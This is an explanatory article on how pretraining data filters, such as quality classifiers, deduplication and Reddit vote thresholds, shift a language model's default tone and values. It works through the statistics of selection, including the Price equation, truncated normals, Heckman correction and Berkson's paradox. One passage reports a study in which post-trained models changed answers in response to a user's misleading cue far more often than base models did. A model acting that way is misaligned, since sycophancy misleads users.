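# How popularity and quality filters in pretraining data shape a language model's tone and values

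## How web text becomes training data

Pretraining data filtering is the selection of the text from which a large language model first learns. Developers collect billions of web pages, discard most of them with automatic rules and scores, and train on the rest. Some keep pages that readers voted for, while others keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or books, or that a small scoring model rates as educational. They favour these methods because the resulting models do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But popular or encyclopedic writing may differ from the rest of the web in emotional tone, confidence and opinions, and a model trained on it could pick up those differences.

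### Why a model imitates its training text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the corpus. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through further training on instructions, preferences and rewards.

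The imitation comes from the quantity that pretraining lowers, the cross-entropy. Write p for the distribution of text in the corpus and q for the model's distribution. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard way to split it:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the corpus, which no model can reduce. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the corpus's, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So a model can lower its loss only by matching the corpus more closely, including its proportions. If one sentence in fifty contains "perhaps", predicting the word in one sentence in ten raises the model's loss, and so does never predicting it. Statisticians call this task density estimation, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same term for pretraining.

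Real models match the corpus only roughly. According to *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, even a small cross-entropy loss gives little control over what a model generates in the worst case. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that errors accumulate as the generated text grows longer, at a similar rate in large and small models. The usual remedy is to drop the least likely tokens at each step, which improves the text but makes it less varied. Phrases that are rare in the corpus can therefore become even rarer in the output.

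### From crawl to corpus

Most large developers keep their training recipes secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole path from web crawl to finished model, including the pretraining corpus, Dolma 3. Dolma 3's web portion shrank as follows.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
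| Blocklist, cleaning rules and English filter | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality selection and topic reweighting | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty ended up in the training data. Very few of the others were excluded for low quality in the ordinary sense.

The pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, counted 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes of uncompressed HTML in the April 2024 crawl alone. Software then strips out the HTML to leave readable text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues), which describes Hugging Face's own FineWeb corpus, compares two ways of extracting text and reports better models from the one that left fewer menus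 and less boilerplate in the text.

The next step filters pages by their surface features. In Dolma 3, a blocklist of web addresses removed about 1% of the pool, mostly spam and adult sites. Limits on length removed 40%, limits on symbols another 22%, and a check for internal repetition 12.5%. A language classifier then removed documents that did not appear to be English, which took out only 2.4% of the pool because the classifier ran late. In the first Dolma corpus, language identification ran near the start and removed 61.7% of the data (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024).

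The thresholds in these seemingly neutral rules greatly affect how much text is kept. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested conventional thresholds on 39.1 billion documents and kept 32.6%. Their own looser rules, which also let mathematics, science and code pages skip the check, kept 87.3%. One conventional rule, a minimum share of alphabetic characters, had removed pages full of formulas. A minimum length presumably removes short personal posts in the same way, whatever their tone, though none of these papers measured this.

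The next step is deduplication. The Olmo team removed exact copies, then documents that shared most of their short word sequences, then passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents. Ettinger and colleagues note that a high number of copies is a weak sign of quality, so keeping one copy of everything discards a crude measure of popularity. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls at once, one crawl from 2013 lost 90% of its text. A model trained on the remaining tenth was worse than one trained on the removed text, and the remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. They switched to deduplicating each crawl separately, which reduced FineWeb from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, and further rules reduced it to 15 trillion.

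Dolma 3 applies its quality classifier only at this stage. The classifier is a small model that scores each document by how closely it resembles examples of good text, which here are mostly answers to questions and chatbot conversations. Soldaini and colleagues object to calling such filters "quality" filters because they consider the criteria "inherently ideological". The objection seems right, at least in that the chosen examples determine what the score measures.

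The last step mixes the web text with other sources. Web pages supply 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Dolma 3 mix, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%. Mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias make up the rest. Web filters can therefore affect the tone of only about three quarters of this corpus.

### Cutoffs, weights, blocklists and reweighting

People say "filter" for several operations that can affect a corpus quite differently.

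A hard cutoff, which statisticians call truncation, keeps every document whose score passes a threshold and drops the rest. The share kept is the retention rate. The threshold can matter as much as the choice of score. Soldaini and colleagues ran classifiers for hateful and sexual content at two thresholds. The permissive setting removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text, and the strict one removed 29.1 to 34.9%. The strict setting generally gave better benchmark results, but they chose the permissive one because they needed the text.

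Sampling by score sets no fixed cutoff. Higher-scoring documents are more likely to be selected, or appear several times, and middling ones still have some chance. Li and colleagues sample this way, with a score that combines quality and diversity. Ettinger and colleagues combine weighting with a cutoff. Within each of 24 topics, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and repeat the rest more often as the score rises, up to seven times at the top. In trials with one-billion-parameter models, this beat every plain cutoff they tried. Because the model reads the favoured documents repeatedly, a count of distinct documents understates the selection.

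A blocklist ignores scores. It removes a page because its address or its wording is on a list, however good the page may be.

Reweighting changes how much of a corpus comes from each source or topic, without assessing individual documents. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different topic mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on benchmarks. The resulting mixture had much more science, mathematics and software and less of other topics. People write about software and about their families in different tones, so reweighting can shift a corpus's tone even if every document within a topic is equally likely to be selected.

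### Three traits that can be counted

"Tone" and "values" are loose words, and claims about filters can only be tested on something countable.

Researchers can measure emotional register by counting emotion words, such as "furious" or "delighted", per thousand words, or by calculating the share of passages that a classifier labels as angry, joyful or neutral. Word counts are transparent but miss negation and irony. Classifiers catch more of these, but they reflect the judgement of whoever labelled their training examples.

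Writers express certainty or doubt through epistemic markers. Hedges such as "perhaps" weaken a claim, and boosters such as "clearly" strengthen it. Counting these markers shows how sure a text sounds, but not whether its author is right.

Value content is the hardest to measure. The usable measure is a stance on a stated issue, such as support for or opposition to a tax, or an answer to a survey question. In a corpus, a classifier or a human reader labels the stance. For a model, a researcher can ask the survey question many times and compare the distribution of its answers with the distribution of human answers.

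*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) applies such counting to 24 features in 1,000 outputs per model. It divides each feature's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in human-written text of the kind the model trained on. Averaged over 13 models, hedging phrases appeared at 83% of the human rate, while headers appeared at about 168 times the human rate. The results come from one independent researcher, and for models with secret training data the baseline is a substitute corpus. A deeper problem is what Mahapatra calls "context shift". The training corpus contains stories, quarrels, recipes and lectures, but people mostly ask a model to explain things. A gap between the output and the whole corpus may only mean that explanations differ from the average page.

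### Default tone and range

A model learns how often each trait appears in different contexts, so it can write a furious letter to a landlord or an encyclopedia entry when asked. Its default tone is the one it uses when the prompt doesn't call for a particular tone.

In a hypothetical corpus, 30% of the text is opinion writing, with 10 boosters (words such as "clearly" and "certainly") per thousand words, and 70% is reference writing, with 2. The overall rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. If a filter cuts opinion writing to 10% of the corpus, the overall rate falls to 2.8, even though the rate within each kind of writing is unchanged. A model that matches the new corpus will use fewer boosters when it writes unprompted. When asked for an opinion column, it should still use about 10 per thousand words, provided that enough columns remained for it to learn from. A filter can therefore change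 a model's default tone substantially while barely affecting the range of tones it can produce, and testing the model with prompts that specify a tone will not reveal the change.

### The argument in four steps

The case that filters shape a model's tone and values needs all of the following to hold.

1. A filter's score correlates with a trait in the raw pool, the text as it stood before that filter.
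2. The kept corpus therefore contains more or less of the trait.
3. A base model trained on the kept corpus shows the changed rate by default.
4. The change survives post-training.

Estimating the correlation between a filter's score and a trait requires a sample of unfiltered text in which both have been measured. Li and colleagues did something similar by correlating their own quality scores with one another. Good writing correlated with coherence at 0.69 and with practical helpfulness at 0.01, so a filter that selects for good writing would favour coherent pages but have little effect on helpfulness. They did not score emotion, certainty or political stance.

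To show that selection changed a corpus, a researcher has to measure the trait the same way before and after selection. They need access to the discarded text to do this. They also need the final training mix, with each document counted as often as the model reads it, because later steps and other sources can dilute or reverse one filter's effect.

To find out whether a change to the corpus also changes the model, developers usually run an ablation, in which they train models that match in everything except the filter. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models this way, mostly with 1.71 billion parameters, using two per version of the data to reduce the effect of chance. They scored the models on benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. To learn about default tone, someone would need to let such models continue neutral openings and count the traits in the output. The models should also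 be base models trained without instruction data, but base training can now include it. About 6% of the text in Olmo 3's "midtraining", a second stage of base training, is instruction data.

Testing whether a filter's effects survive post-training is the most expensive step. The direct test is to pretrain the same model design on two differently filtered corpora, give both models the same post-training, and measure them again. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) considered a similar test for cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when only the framing changes, but called it "costly and unrealistic". They instead took two existing base models, trained each separately on both models' instruction data, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data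 did. This supports the idea that traits from pretraining last, but the base models differed in architecture as well as corpus, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a filter.

Other traits seem to come mostly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that four of five base models changed an answer because of a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion, only 0.2 to 4% as often as their post-trained versions. Post-training also affects opinions. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), base models shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70% of their human size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. The evidence on style conflicts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found base models often closer to human writing than instruction-tuned ones, but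 Mahapatra found no significant difference between the two. Mahapatra's result is weak evidence that post-training doesn't change style, because it rests on four pairs of models and the average distortion rose thirteenfold in one of them. If post-training can change a trait this much, it could easily hide a small difference left by a filter.

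## What selecting on one score does to other traits

Filtering a corpus by one score also changes any trait correlated with that score, including traits the developer never considered. Statisticians, economists and animal breeders have already worked out how to calculate the size of these side effects, and their results apply to documents with little change.

### The reweighting rule

Suppose a filter keeps document x with probability w(x). If p(x) is the document's share of the raw pool, its expected share of the kept corpus is

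p_kept(x) = w(x) p(x) / E[w]

E[w] is the mean of w over the pool, which is the overall retention rate. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to one again. For a hard cutoff, w is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. For sampling by score, as in the randomised cutoff used for GPT-3's web data, w lies between 0 and 1. If a developer repeats high-scoring pages, as in Dolma 3, w is the expected number of copies and can exceed 1.

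Statisticians call the result a weighted distribution, and *Weighted Lomax distribution* credits the unified concept to Rao. The classic cases are surveys that reach some people more easily than others. If a researcher asks schoolchildren how many children their family has, a family with three children has three chances to appear and a family with one child has one. If half of all families have one child and half have three, the true mean is 2 but the survey's mean is 2.5. Training has this kind of bias even before any filtering. A model is trained on tokens, so a long document counts for more than a short one, and "share" is best understood as share of tokens.

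Suppose a pool of a million documents of equal length includes 40,000 (4%) about grief. A filter keeps 3% of the grief writing and 10% of everything else, perhaps because personal writing looks unlike the texts its designers chose as good examples. That leaves 1,200 documents about grief and 96,000 others, so grief writing falls from 4% to about 1.2% of the corpus. The filter has no rule about grief, and a search of the kept corpus would still find plenty of writing about it.

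This calculation is quicker with odds. Grief writing starts at odds of 4 to 96, or 0.042. Multiplying by the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.3, gives odds of 0.0125, or the same 1.2% share. For a given starting share, the result depends only on that ratio. Pass rates of 30% and 100% would have produced the same share while keeping far more text, so the overall retention rate is a poor measure of how much a filter has changed the makeup of a corpus.

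### The Price equation

Many traits come in degrees. Let z be any trait expressed as a number, such as boosters per thousand words. Its mean in the kept corpus is E[wz] / E[w]. Subtracting the raw mean, E[z], gives the change:

Δ(mean of z) = E[wz] / E[w] − E[z] = (E[wz] − E[w] E[z]) / E[w] = Cov(w, z) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when documents with more of the trait are more likely to pass and negative when they are less likely to. George Price published the formula in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). He derived it for gene frequencies, with w as the number of offspring, but saw that it applied more generally. For example, he noted that if students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, it gives the difference in mean IQ between those who start and those who finish. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies the equation to changes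 in language.

The grief example fits the formula if z is 1 for grief writing and 0 for everything else. The covariance is 0.0012 − 0.0972 × 0.04 = −0.0027. Dividing by the retention rate of 0.0972 gives a change of −0.028, so the share of grief writing falls from 4% to 1.2%.

The full equation has a second term for changes within each item between the old population and the new one. In biology, this covers systematic differences between parents and offspring. The term is zero for a filter that keeps or drops whole documents, because the documents themselves don't change. Steps that cut text out of documents, such as removing repeated passages, make the term nonzero, so a before-and-after comparison of a whole pipeline mixes the effects of selection and editing.

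Critics have called the equation empty. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner agrees that it is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but defends it as a general definition of selection. The critics have a point, since the equation can't show what a filter does until someone measures the covariance in the raw pool. But because it is an identity, it needs few assumptions. Gardner stresses that it is exact even if the relationship between w and z is strongly nonlinear.

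The covariance between pass rate and a trait gives only the change in the trait's mean, however. Suppose a third of a pool is flat in tone, a third moderately emotional and a third intensely emotional, and a filter passes 6%, 18% and 6% of these groups, respectively. The covariance between pass rate and emotion is zero, so the mean doesn't change. Yet moderately emotional writing rises from 33% of the text to 60%, while the flat and intense groups each fall from 33% to 20%.

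### Keeping the top of a bell curve

Researchers seldom know the pass rate for each level of a trait. Often they can estimate only the correlation between the score and the trait. To predict the filter's effect on the trait from that correlation, they have to assume how the data are distributed, usually that both the score and the trait follow a bell curve.

Let S be the score and Z the trait, each on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

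Z = rS + √(1 − r²) · e

where e is normal noise unrelated to S. Keeping only documents with S above a cutoff c leaves the noise alone, so the whole change in Z comes through S:

E[Z | S > c] = r · E[S | S > c] = r · φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

Here φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area to the right of the cutoff, which is the retention rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the inverse Mills ratio, written λ below, which equals the mean score of the kept documents.

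Animal and plant breeders use the same formula. They select on something they can measure, such as the average performance of an animal's siblings, to change something they can't observe directly. Walsh's *Short-Term Selection Response* (2023) gives the response as intensity times accuracy times spread, where intensity is the inverse Mills ratio and accuracy is the correlation between the measure and the wanted trait. Breeders look for a measure that makes this correlation high, while someone worried about side effects would want the correlation between the quality score and a trait such as expressed doubt to be close to zero.

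The ratios in the following table are Walsh's. The other two columns apply the formula to a trait with a correlation of −0.2.

| Share kept | Inverse Mills ratio | Change in mean of Z (standard deviations) | Documents over 2 standard deviations high in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0.798 | −0.16 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.400 | −0.28 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.755 | −0.35 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.063 | −0.41 | 0.7% |
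| 1% | 2.665 | −0.53 | 0.5% |

Even when a trait's correlation with the score is a weak −0.2, keeping the top 10% of documents by score lowers the trait's mean by 0.35 standard deviations. At that correlation, the score accounts for only 4% of the variance in the trait, and the relationship would be hard to see on a scatter plot. The variance of Z among kept documents is 1 − r²λ(λ − c), which is 0.967 here, so the standard deviation falls by less than 2%.

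The tails change the most. Documents more than 2 standard deviations above the mean in Z fall from 2.3% of the text to about 0.8%, while those equally far below it roughly double, to 4.7%. If Z is emotional intensity, an ordinary page in the kept corpus would seem much like one in the pool, but the most intense writing would be much rarer. A researcher who compared only averages could easily dismiss the difference as small.

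Tightening the filter has diminishing effects on the mean. Keeping the top 1% of text instead of the top 10% discards nine tenths of what remained but increases the shift by only about half, so the first, fairly lenient cut causes most of the side effect.

The kept corpus may also show little sign of this shift. Arnold, Beaver and colleagues (1993), in *The Nontruncated Marginal of a Truncated Bivariate Normal Distribution*, studied data filtered by a cutoff on one variable, with only the other variable recorded. The recorded variable follows a slightly lopsided bell curve, the skew-normal. They warn that even a large sample may contain no usable information about the skew. With a correlation as weak as −0.2, the skew would be tiny, so measuring the shift requires a sample of the raw pool.

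### Where the bell curve misleads

Many textual traits are not normally distributed. Plenty of pages contain no emotion words, for example, so counts pile up at zero and trail off in a long tail. The scores used to select documents can also depart from a bell curve. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) ranked documents from a web corpus called DCLM by how well their vocabulary matched a set of benchmarks, then kept the top 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. The match improved most when they discarded the worst-matching fifth, and by less at each later step. If the scores followed a bell curve, the four steps would raise the mean by 0.35, 0.29, 0.32 and 0.43 standard deviations, with the biggest gain last. The comparison is rough because their measure of the match is logarithmic, but a long tail of badly matching documents would explain the difference.

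Correlations understate a filter's effect most seriously when the affected text is rare. Suppose 1% of a pool is written in some dialect, and a filter rejects all of it while passing 10% of everything else. The correlation between dialect and passing the filter is only −0.03. Someone who saw that figure would probably conclude that the filter hardly affects the dialect, even though it removes all of it. Pass rates for each group are a safer measure.

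The correlation between two traits also depends on whether it is measured before or after filtering. In the worked case above, S and Z have a correlation of −0.2 in the raw pool but only −0.08 among the top 10%, because the kept documents have similar S scores. Public web corpora have usually been through several filters already, so a researcher who used one as a stand-in for raw text could underestimate the correlation by more than half, and so underestimate the original filter's side effect. The slope is more stable, since one extra unit of S goes with 0.2 fewer units of Z both before and after the cut.

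The slope can also vary across the pool. Spam tends to have low quality scores and a lot of exaggerated language, so it could be the only reason quality and boosters are negatively correlated. If an earlier step had already removed the spam, the quality filter might leave boosters unchanged or even increase them. The correlation therefore has to be measured on the text that reaches the filter.

### Heckman's selection problem

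Selecting documents on one score can change how traits correlate, as well as how much of each trait the kept corpus contains. A correlation among the kept documents may therefore not hold in the pool they were selected from.

The economist James Heckman analysed this problem using wages. Wage data exist only for people with jobs. In the models that Heckman worked with, a woman takes a job if the wage she could earn exceeds the lowest wage she would accept. Write her potential wage as Xβ + U, where X stands for things the researcher knows, such as schooling, and U for everything else. She works if another quantity, Xγ + V, is above zero. The average wage among working women with characteristics X is then

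Xβ + E[U | V > −Xγ]

If U and V are unrelated, the second part is zero and an ordinary regression gives the right β. If they are related, the second part varies with X, and a regression that leaves it out includes its effect in the estimate for X. For example, having children might affect whether a woman works but not the wage she could earn. Children could still appear to affect wages among women who work. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats this as a missing variable problem. When U and V are normal, the missing variable is again the inverse Mills ratio, with a different value for each woman.

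A quality cutoff can also make different kinds of writing more alike. Suppose forum posts have an average quality score of -1 and encyclopedia articles an average of 1, with scores in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the cutoff is 1, a forum post must score 2 standard deviations above the average post to pass, while half of the articles pass. If formality has a correlation of 0.5 with the score within each group, the kept posts average 1.19 standard deviations more formal than forum posts in general, while the kept articles average only 0.40 more formal than articles in general, so the gap in formality between the two groups shrinks by 0.79. A model trained on this corpus would learn an unusually formal version of a forum post and would write that way even when a user asked for a forum post.

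To apply Heckman's remedy, a researcher first estimates each woman's probability of working, using data on women with and without jobs, then calculates her inverse Mills ratio and adds it to the wage regression. The method needs some information about the women who don't work. Applying it to text would require similar information about the rejected documents, which is missing when a developer publishes only the finished corpus.

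### When tone within a topic survives

Some selection leaves relationships intact. Let t be a document's topic and z its tone. If a filter's decision depends only on topic, every document on the same topic has the same chance of passing, w(t), and

p(z | t, kept) = w(t) p(z | t) / w(t) = p(z | t)

The pass rate cancels out, so the mix of tones within each topic stays as it was in the pool. This is a case of what machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) explains that under covariate shift only the distribution of inputs changes, while the distribution of outputs for any given input stays the same, which makes selection bias much easier to handle.

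If the filter's decision depends on tone, the pass rates for different tones don't cancel out. Suppose a pool is split equally between pages about family and pages about software. One filter selects only on topic, passing 5% of family pages and 20% of software pages. Another selects only on tone, passing 5% of angry pages and 15% of calm ones.

| Share of angry pages | Raw pool | After the topic filter | After the tone filter |
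|---|---|---|---|
| Among family pages | 20% | 20% | 7.7% |
| Among software pages | 5% | 5% | 1.7% |
| In the whole corpus | 12.5% | 8% | 4.5% |

Both the topic filter and the tone filter make the corpus calmer. But when a page's first line is about a family dispute, a model trained on the topic-filtered corpus should predict anger as often as one trained on the unfiltered corpus. A model trained on the tone-filtered corpus should predict it much less often.

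Few real filters select only for subject or only for style. A classifier that scores a page from its words responds to both, because a word like "custody" reflects the subject and a word like "furious" reflects the style. Ranking documents separately within each topic, as the Olmo team did, prevents the quality score from favouring one topic over another, but it doesn't stop the score from selecting for style. The score then selects only among documents on the same topic, where style probably accounts for more of the difference between high and low scores.

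Researchers can sometimes undo selection by weighting each kept case by the inverse of its chance of passing. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) describes how this recovers the true distribution under covariate shift. In the grief example, counting each grief document 33 times and every other document 10 times would restore the 4%. When selection is severe, a few documents represent many missing ones, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites work showing that the errors can then become very large. The method fails completely where the chance of passing is zero, as it is for everything below a hard cutoff.

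### Berkson's paradox

Selecting from a pool can create a relationship between two traits that are unrelated in the pool as a whole. Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician, described this effect, now called Berkson's paradox, in his 1946 paper *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. A hospital patient without diabetes must have been admitted for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder. Among patients, the two diseases can therefore seem to exclude each other even if they are unrelated in the general population.

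Suppose that 20% of pages in a pool are well sourced, 30% are entertaining, and the two traits are independent. People recommend a page if it has either one, and a filter keeps only recommended pages. Out of 1,000 pages:

| | Entertaining | Not entertaining |
|---|---|---|
| Well sourced | 60 (kept) | 140 (kept) |
| Not well sourced | 240 (kept) | 560 (dropped) |

In the pool, 20% of pages are well sourced, whether or not they are entertaining. In the kept corpus, that share is still 20% for entertaining pages but 100% for dull ones. A model trained on this corpus would learn that dry prose comes with good sources and lively prose usually doesn't. This false contrast arises entirely because the filter removed the dull pages that weren't well sourced. If a user asks for something entertaining, the model should cite sources about as often as entertaining pages in the pool do.

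This doesn't happen with every filter that responds to both traits. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, give an exact condition. They write the chance of selection as

log P(kept | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

and show that selection multiplies the odds ratio between X and Y, a standard measure of association for yes-or-no traits, by exp(δ₃). If δ₃ is zero, each trait multiplies the chance of passing by a fixed factor whatever the other trait is, and the odds ratio survives. They prove similar results for continuous outcomes and for counts, which would include the number of hedges on a page.

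Suppose 20% of pages are well sourced, independently of whether they are entertaining. A page with neither trait passes the filter 2% of the time, a page that is only well sourced 6%, and a page that is only entertaining 8%. If pages with both traits pass 24% of the time (2% × 3 × 4), well-sourced pages make up 43% of the kept pages, whether entertaining or dull. Filtering has made both traits more common but left them independent. If pages with both pass only 12% of the time, because the advantages add instead of multiplying, the odds ratio among kept pages falls from 1 to 0.5 and the traits appear opposed. If pages with both pass more than 24% of the time, the traits appear to go together.

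Keeping only documents above a cutoff on a total score often makes the score's ingredients negatively correlated in the kept corpus, because a document strong in one ingredient needs less of the other. The strength of this effect, known as Berkson's paradox, depends on how much of the score the two ingredients make up. If the score is the sum of two independent normal traits, keeping the top 10% gives them a correlation of −0.71. If each trait has a correlation of only 0.2 with the score, the induced correlation is about −0.03, which is negligible. The effect is a serious concern where a few qualities decide what passes, as they may when people vote, but less so for traits like tone that are only loosely related to a classifier's score.

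Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that weighting can fail to remove such effects. Researchers often estimate the chance of selection with a simple logistic model that leaves out the interaction between the traits. Since the bias depends on that interaction, the resulting weights don't adequately correct it.

### Several filters in a row

When one filter follows another, a document's chance of surviving both is w₁(x) times w₂(x), where w₁(x) is its chance of passing the first filter and w₂(x) is its chance of passing the second once it has passed the first. The odds of a type of text therefore change by the product of the filters' pass-rate ratios. Three filters that each pass grief writing 70% as often as other text would cut its odds to 0.7³, or 34%, of what they were. Its share would fall from 4% to 1.4%, close to the result of the single harsh filter. Someone who examined each filter separately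 might still find all three acceptable.

When a developer filters text on two scores, the combined shift in a bell-curve trait depends on how much the scores overlap. Suppose the developer keeps the top half of the pool by one score and then the top fifth of what remains by another, which leaves 10% of the text. Each score has a correlation of −0.2 with the trait. If the two scores are identical, the trait's mean falls by 0.35 standard deviations, the same as with a single filter that keeps 10%. If they are independent, the shifts add, and the mean falls by 0.16 + 0.28 = 0.44 standard deviations. Independent filters therefore change the text's tone more, even though the same amount of text remains.

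Filters can also have opposite effects. If a vote threshold passes angry posts twice as often as calm ones, and a toxicity filter later passes them half as often, the share of angry posts ends up where it started. Measuring that share would show no change, even though the surviving posts are only those that were both popular and free of insults.

Developers could add further rounds of selection by filtering a model's own output and training its successor on the result.

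### From the corpus to the model

Pretraining pushes a model towards the distribution of its training text, so a model that fitted the kept corpus perfectly would have the distribution p_kept. Given an opening that is equally common in every register, it would continue in each register in proportion to that register's share of the kept corpus. Its default tone should therefore follow the filtered proportions rather than those of the raw pool.

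Prompts work differently because they provide evidence about the register. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is grief writing, given its opening words, are the odds in the corpus multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common those words are in grief writing than elsewhere. If the grief writing that a filter keeps is typical of grief writing as a whole, the filter changes only the odds in the corpus. The table below applies hypothetical likelihood ratios to the earlier example.

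| Opening | Likelihood ratio | Chance of grief writing, raw pool | Chance of grief writing, kept corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "This morning I" | 1 | 4% | 1.2% |
| Suggestive, such as "Her coat still hangs" | 30 | 56% | 27% |
| Explicit, such as "Six weeks after my mother's funeral" | 2,000 | 99% | 96% |

The filter has almost no effect when the prompt is explicit, so a model can still write convincingly in a register that has become rare in its training data. The effect is largest, in percentage points, for suggestive openings, which could reasonably be read either way.

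Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that a corpus's word frequencies carry over into a model. They trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four corpora. On all ten benchmarks, models were more accurate when their corpus's word frequencies were closer to the benchmark's. Almost every benchmark word appeared in all four corpora, so the difference lay in how often the words occurred.

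Those corpora differ in other ways too, so the filtering experiment on DCLM is better evidence. Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection, with three runs per selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks used for selection rose each time they kept a smaller share of the documents, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. Selecting for certain words made the models better at predicting text that uses those words. But the benchmarks only measure which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability, not what tone it uses when it writes freely, so an effect on default tone remains an inference.

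Real models depart from the ideal in ways that matter more for rare registers. Dropping unlikely tokens during generation can exaggerate a filter's effect. In the extreme case, where the software always follows the more probable register, a model trained on the raw pool would always write about grief after the table's suggestive opening (56% probability), and one trained on the kept corpus never would (27%). Errors also build up over long passages, as Cao and colleagues found, so even a model that starts in the right register may not stay in it.

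Filtering is more of a risk when it leaves unusual examples than when it leaves few. If 1.2% of a corpus the size of Dolma 3's 5.9-trillion-token training mix were grief writing, the model would still be trained on about 70 billion tokens of it. But if a filter passes 3% of grief writing, that 3% is probably not a random sample. The filter may keep magazine essays and advice from counsellors and drop most of what people post late at night. A model trained on the result could still write about grief whenever a user asked, but it would write in the style of the essays.

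## Selecting by votes and links

When a filter scores text by vote count, the score's correlation with tone depends on how many people voted and what they saw beforehand.

Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of topic communities called subreddits. Users submit posts, many of which link to other websites, and comment on them. Other users vote posts and comments up or down. The score, which Reddit calls karma, is roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes, and starts at one because the author's own vote counts.

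### How developers have used votes

OpenAI used Reddit votes to build WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2. Paying people to check a whole web crawl would have cost too much, so Radford, Wu and colleagues collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least three karma (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They treated that score as a sign that other people had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Posts start at one karma, so two net upvotes from other people were enough.

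According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI first took links from posts up to December 2017 that scored at least three karma. It then removed repeated addresses, left out Wikipedia because it already had a separate copy, and cleaned the rest with rules it didn't disclose. Because OpenAI removed duplicates after applying the karma threshold, a page linked from ten posts had ten chances to qualify but entered the corpus only once. If each post independently had a 30% chance of reaching three karma, a page with one link would get in 30% of the time and a page with ten links 97% of the time. Votes beyond the threshold made no difference, so a page whose post scored 3 counted as much as one whose post scored 30,000.

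WebText is unavailable, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) analysed an open-source replica, OpenWebText, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. 1% of its 311,000 web domains supply 75% of its documents. The largest sources are the BBC and the Guardian, with 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters. The top ten, nearly all news sites, supply about 10.6% in total. Blog platforms, sports sites and technology news are also common. Gururangan and colleagues expect formal writing to dominate such a corpus, which seems likely because newspapers follow style guides, but they didn't measure formality in OpenWebText. Their figures also cover only the links that passed the vote threshold. Reddit's users may link mostly to large news sites regardless of votes, in which case the choice of Reddit shaped the corpus more than the threshold did.

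For the original Dolma corpus, Soldaini and colleagues filtered the Reddit comments themselves, removing those with a net score below three. Their reasons, taken from earlier research, were that low scores are more common deep inside a conversation and for content likely to lead to emotionally charged exchanges. The ablation they describe for this part of the corpus compared ways of formatting threads, so it doesn't show what the vote rule did. They also removed comments shorter than 500 characters, or roughly 80 to 90 words, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. The remaining Reddit text makes up about 3% of Dolma's tokens, so the vote rule can't have changed the tone of the whole corpus much, though it could affect how a model writes when a prompt looks like a forum comment.

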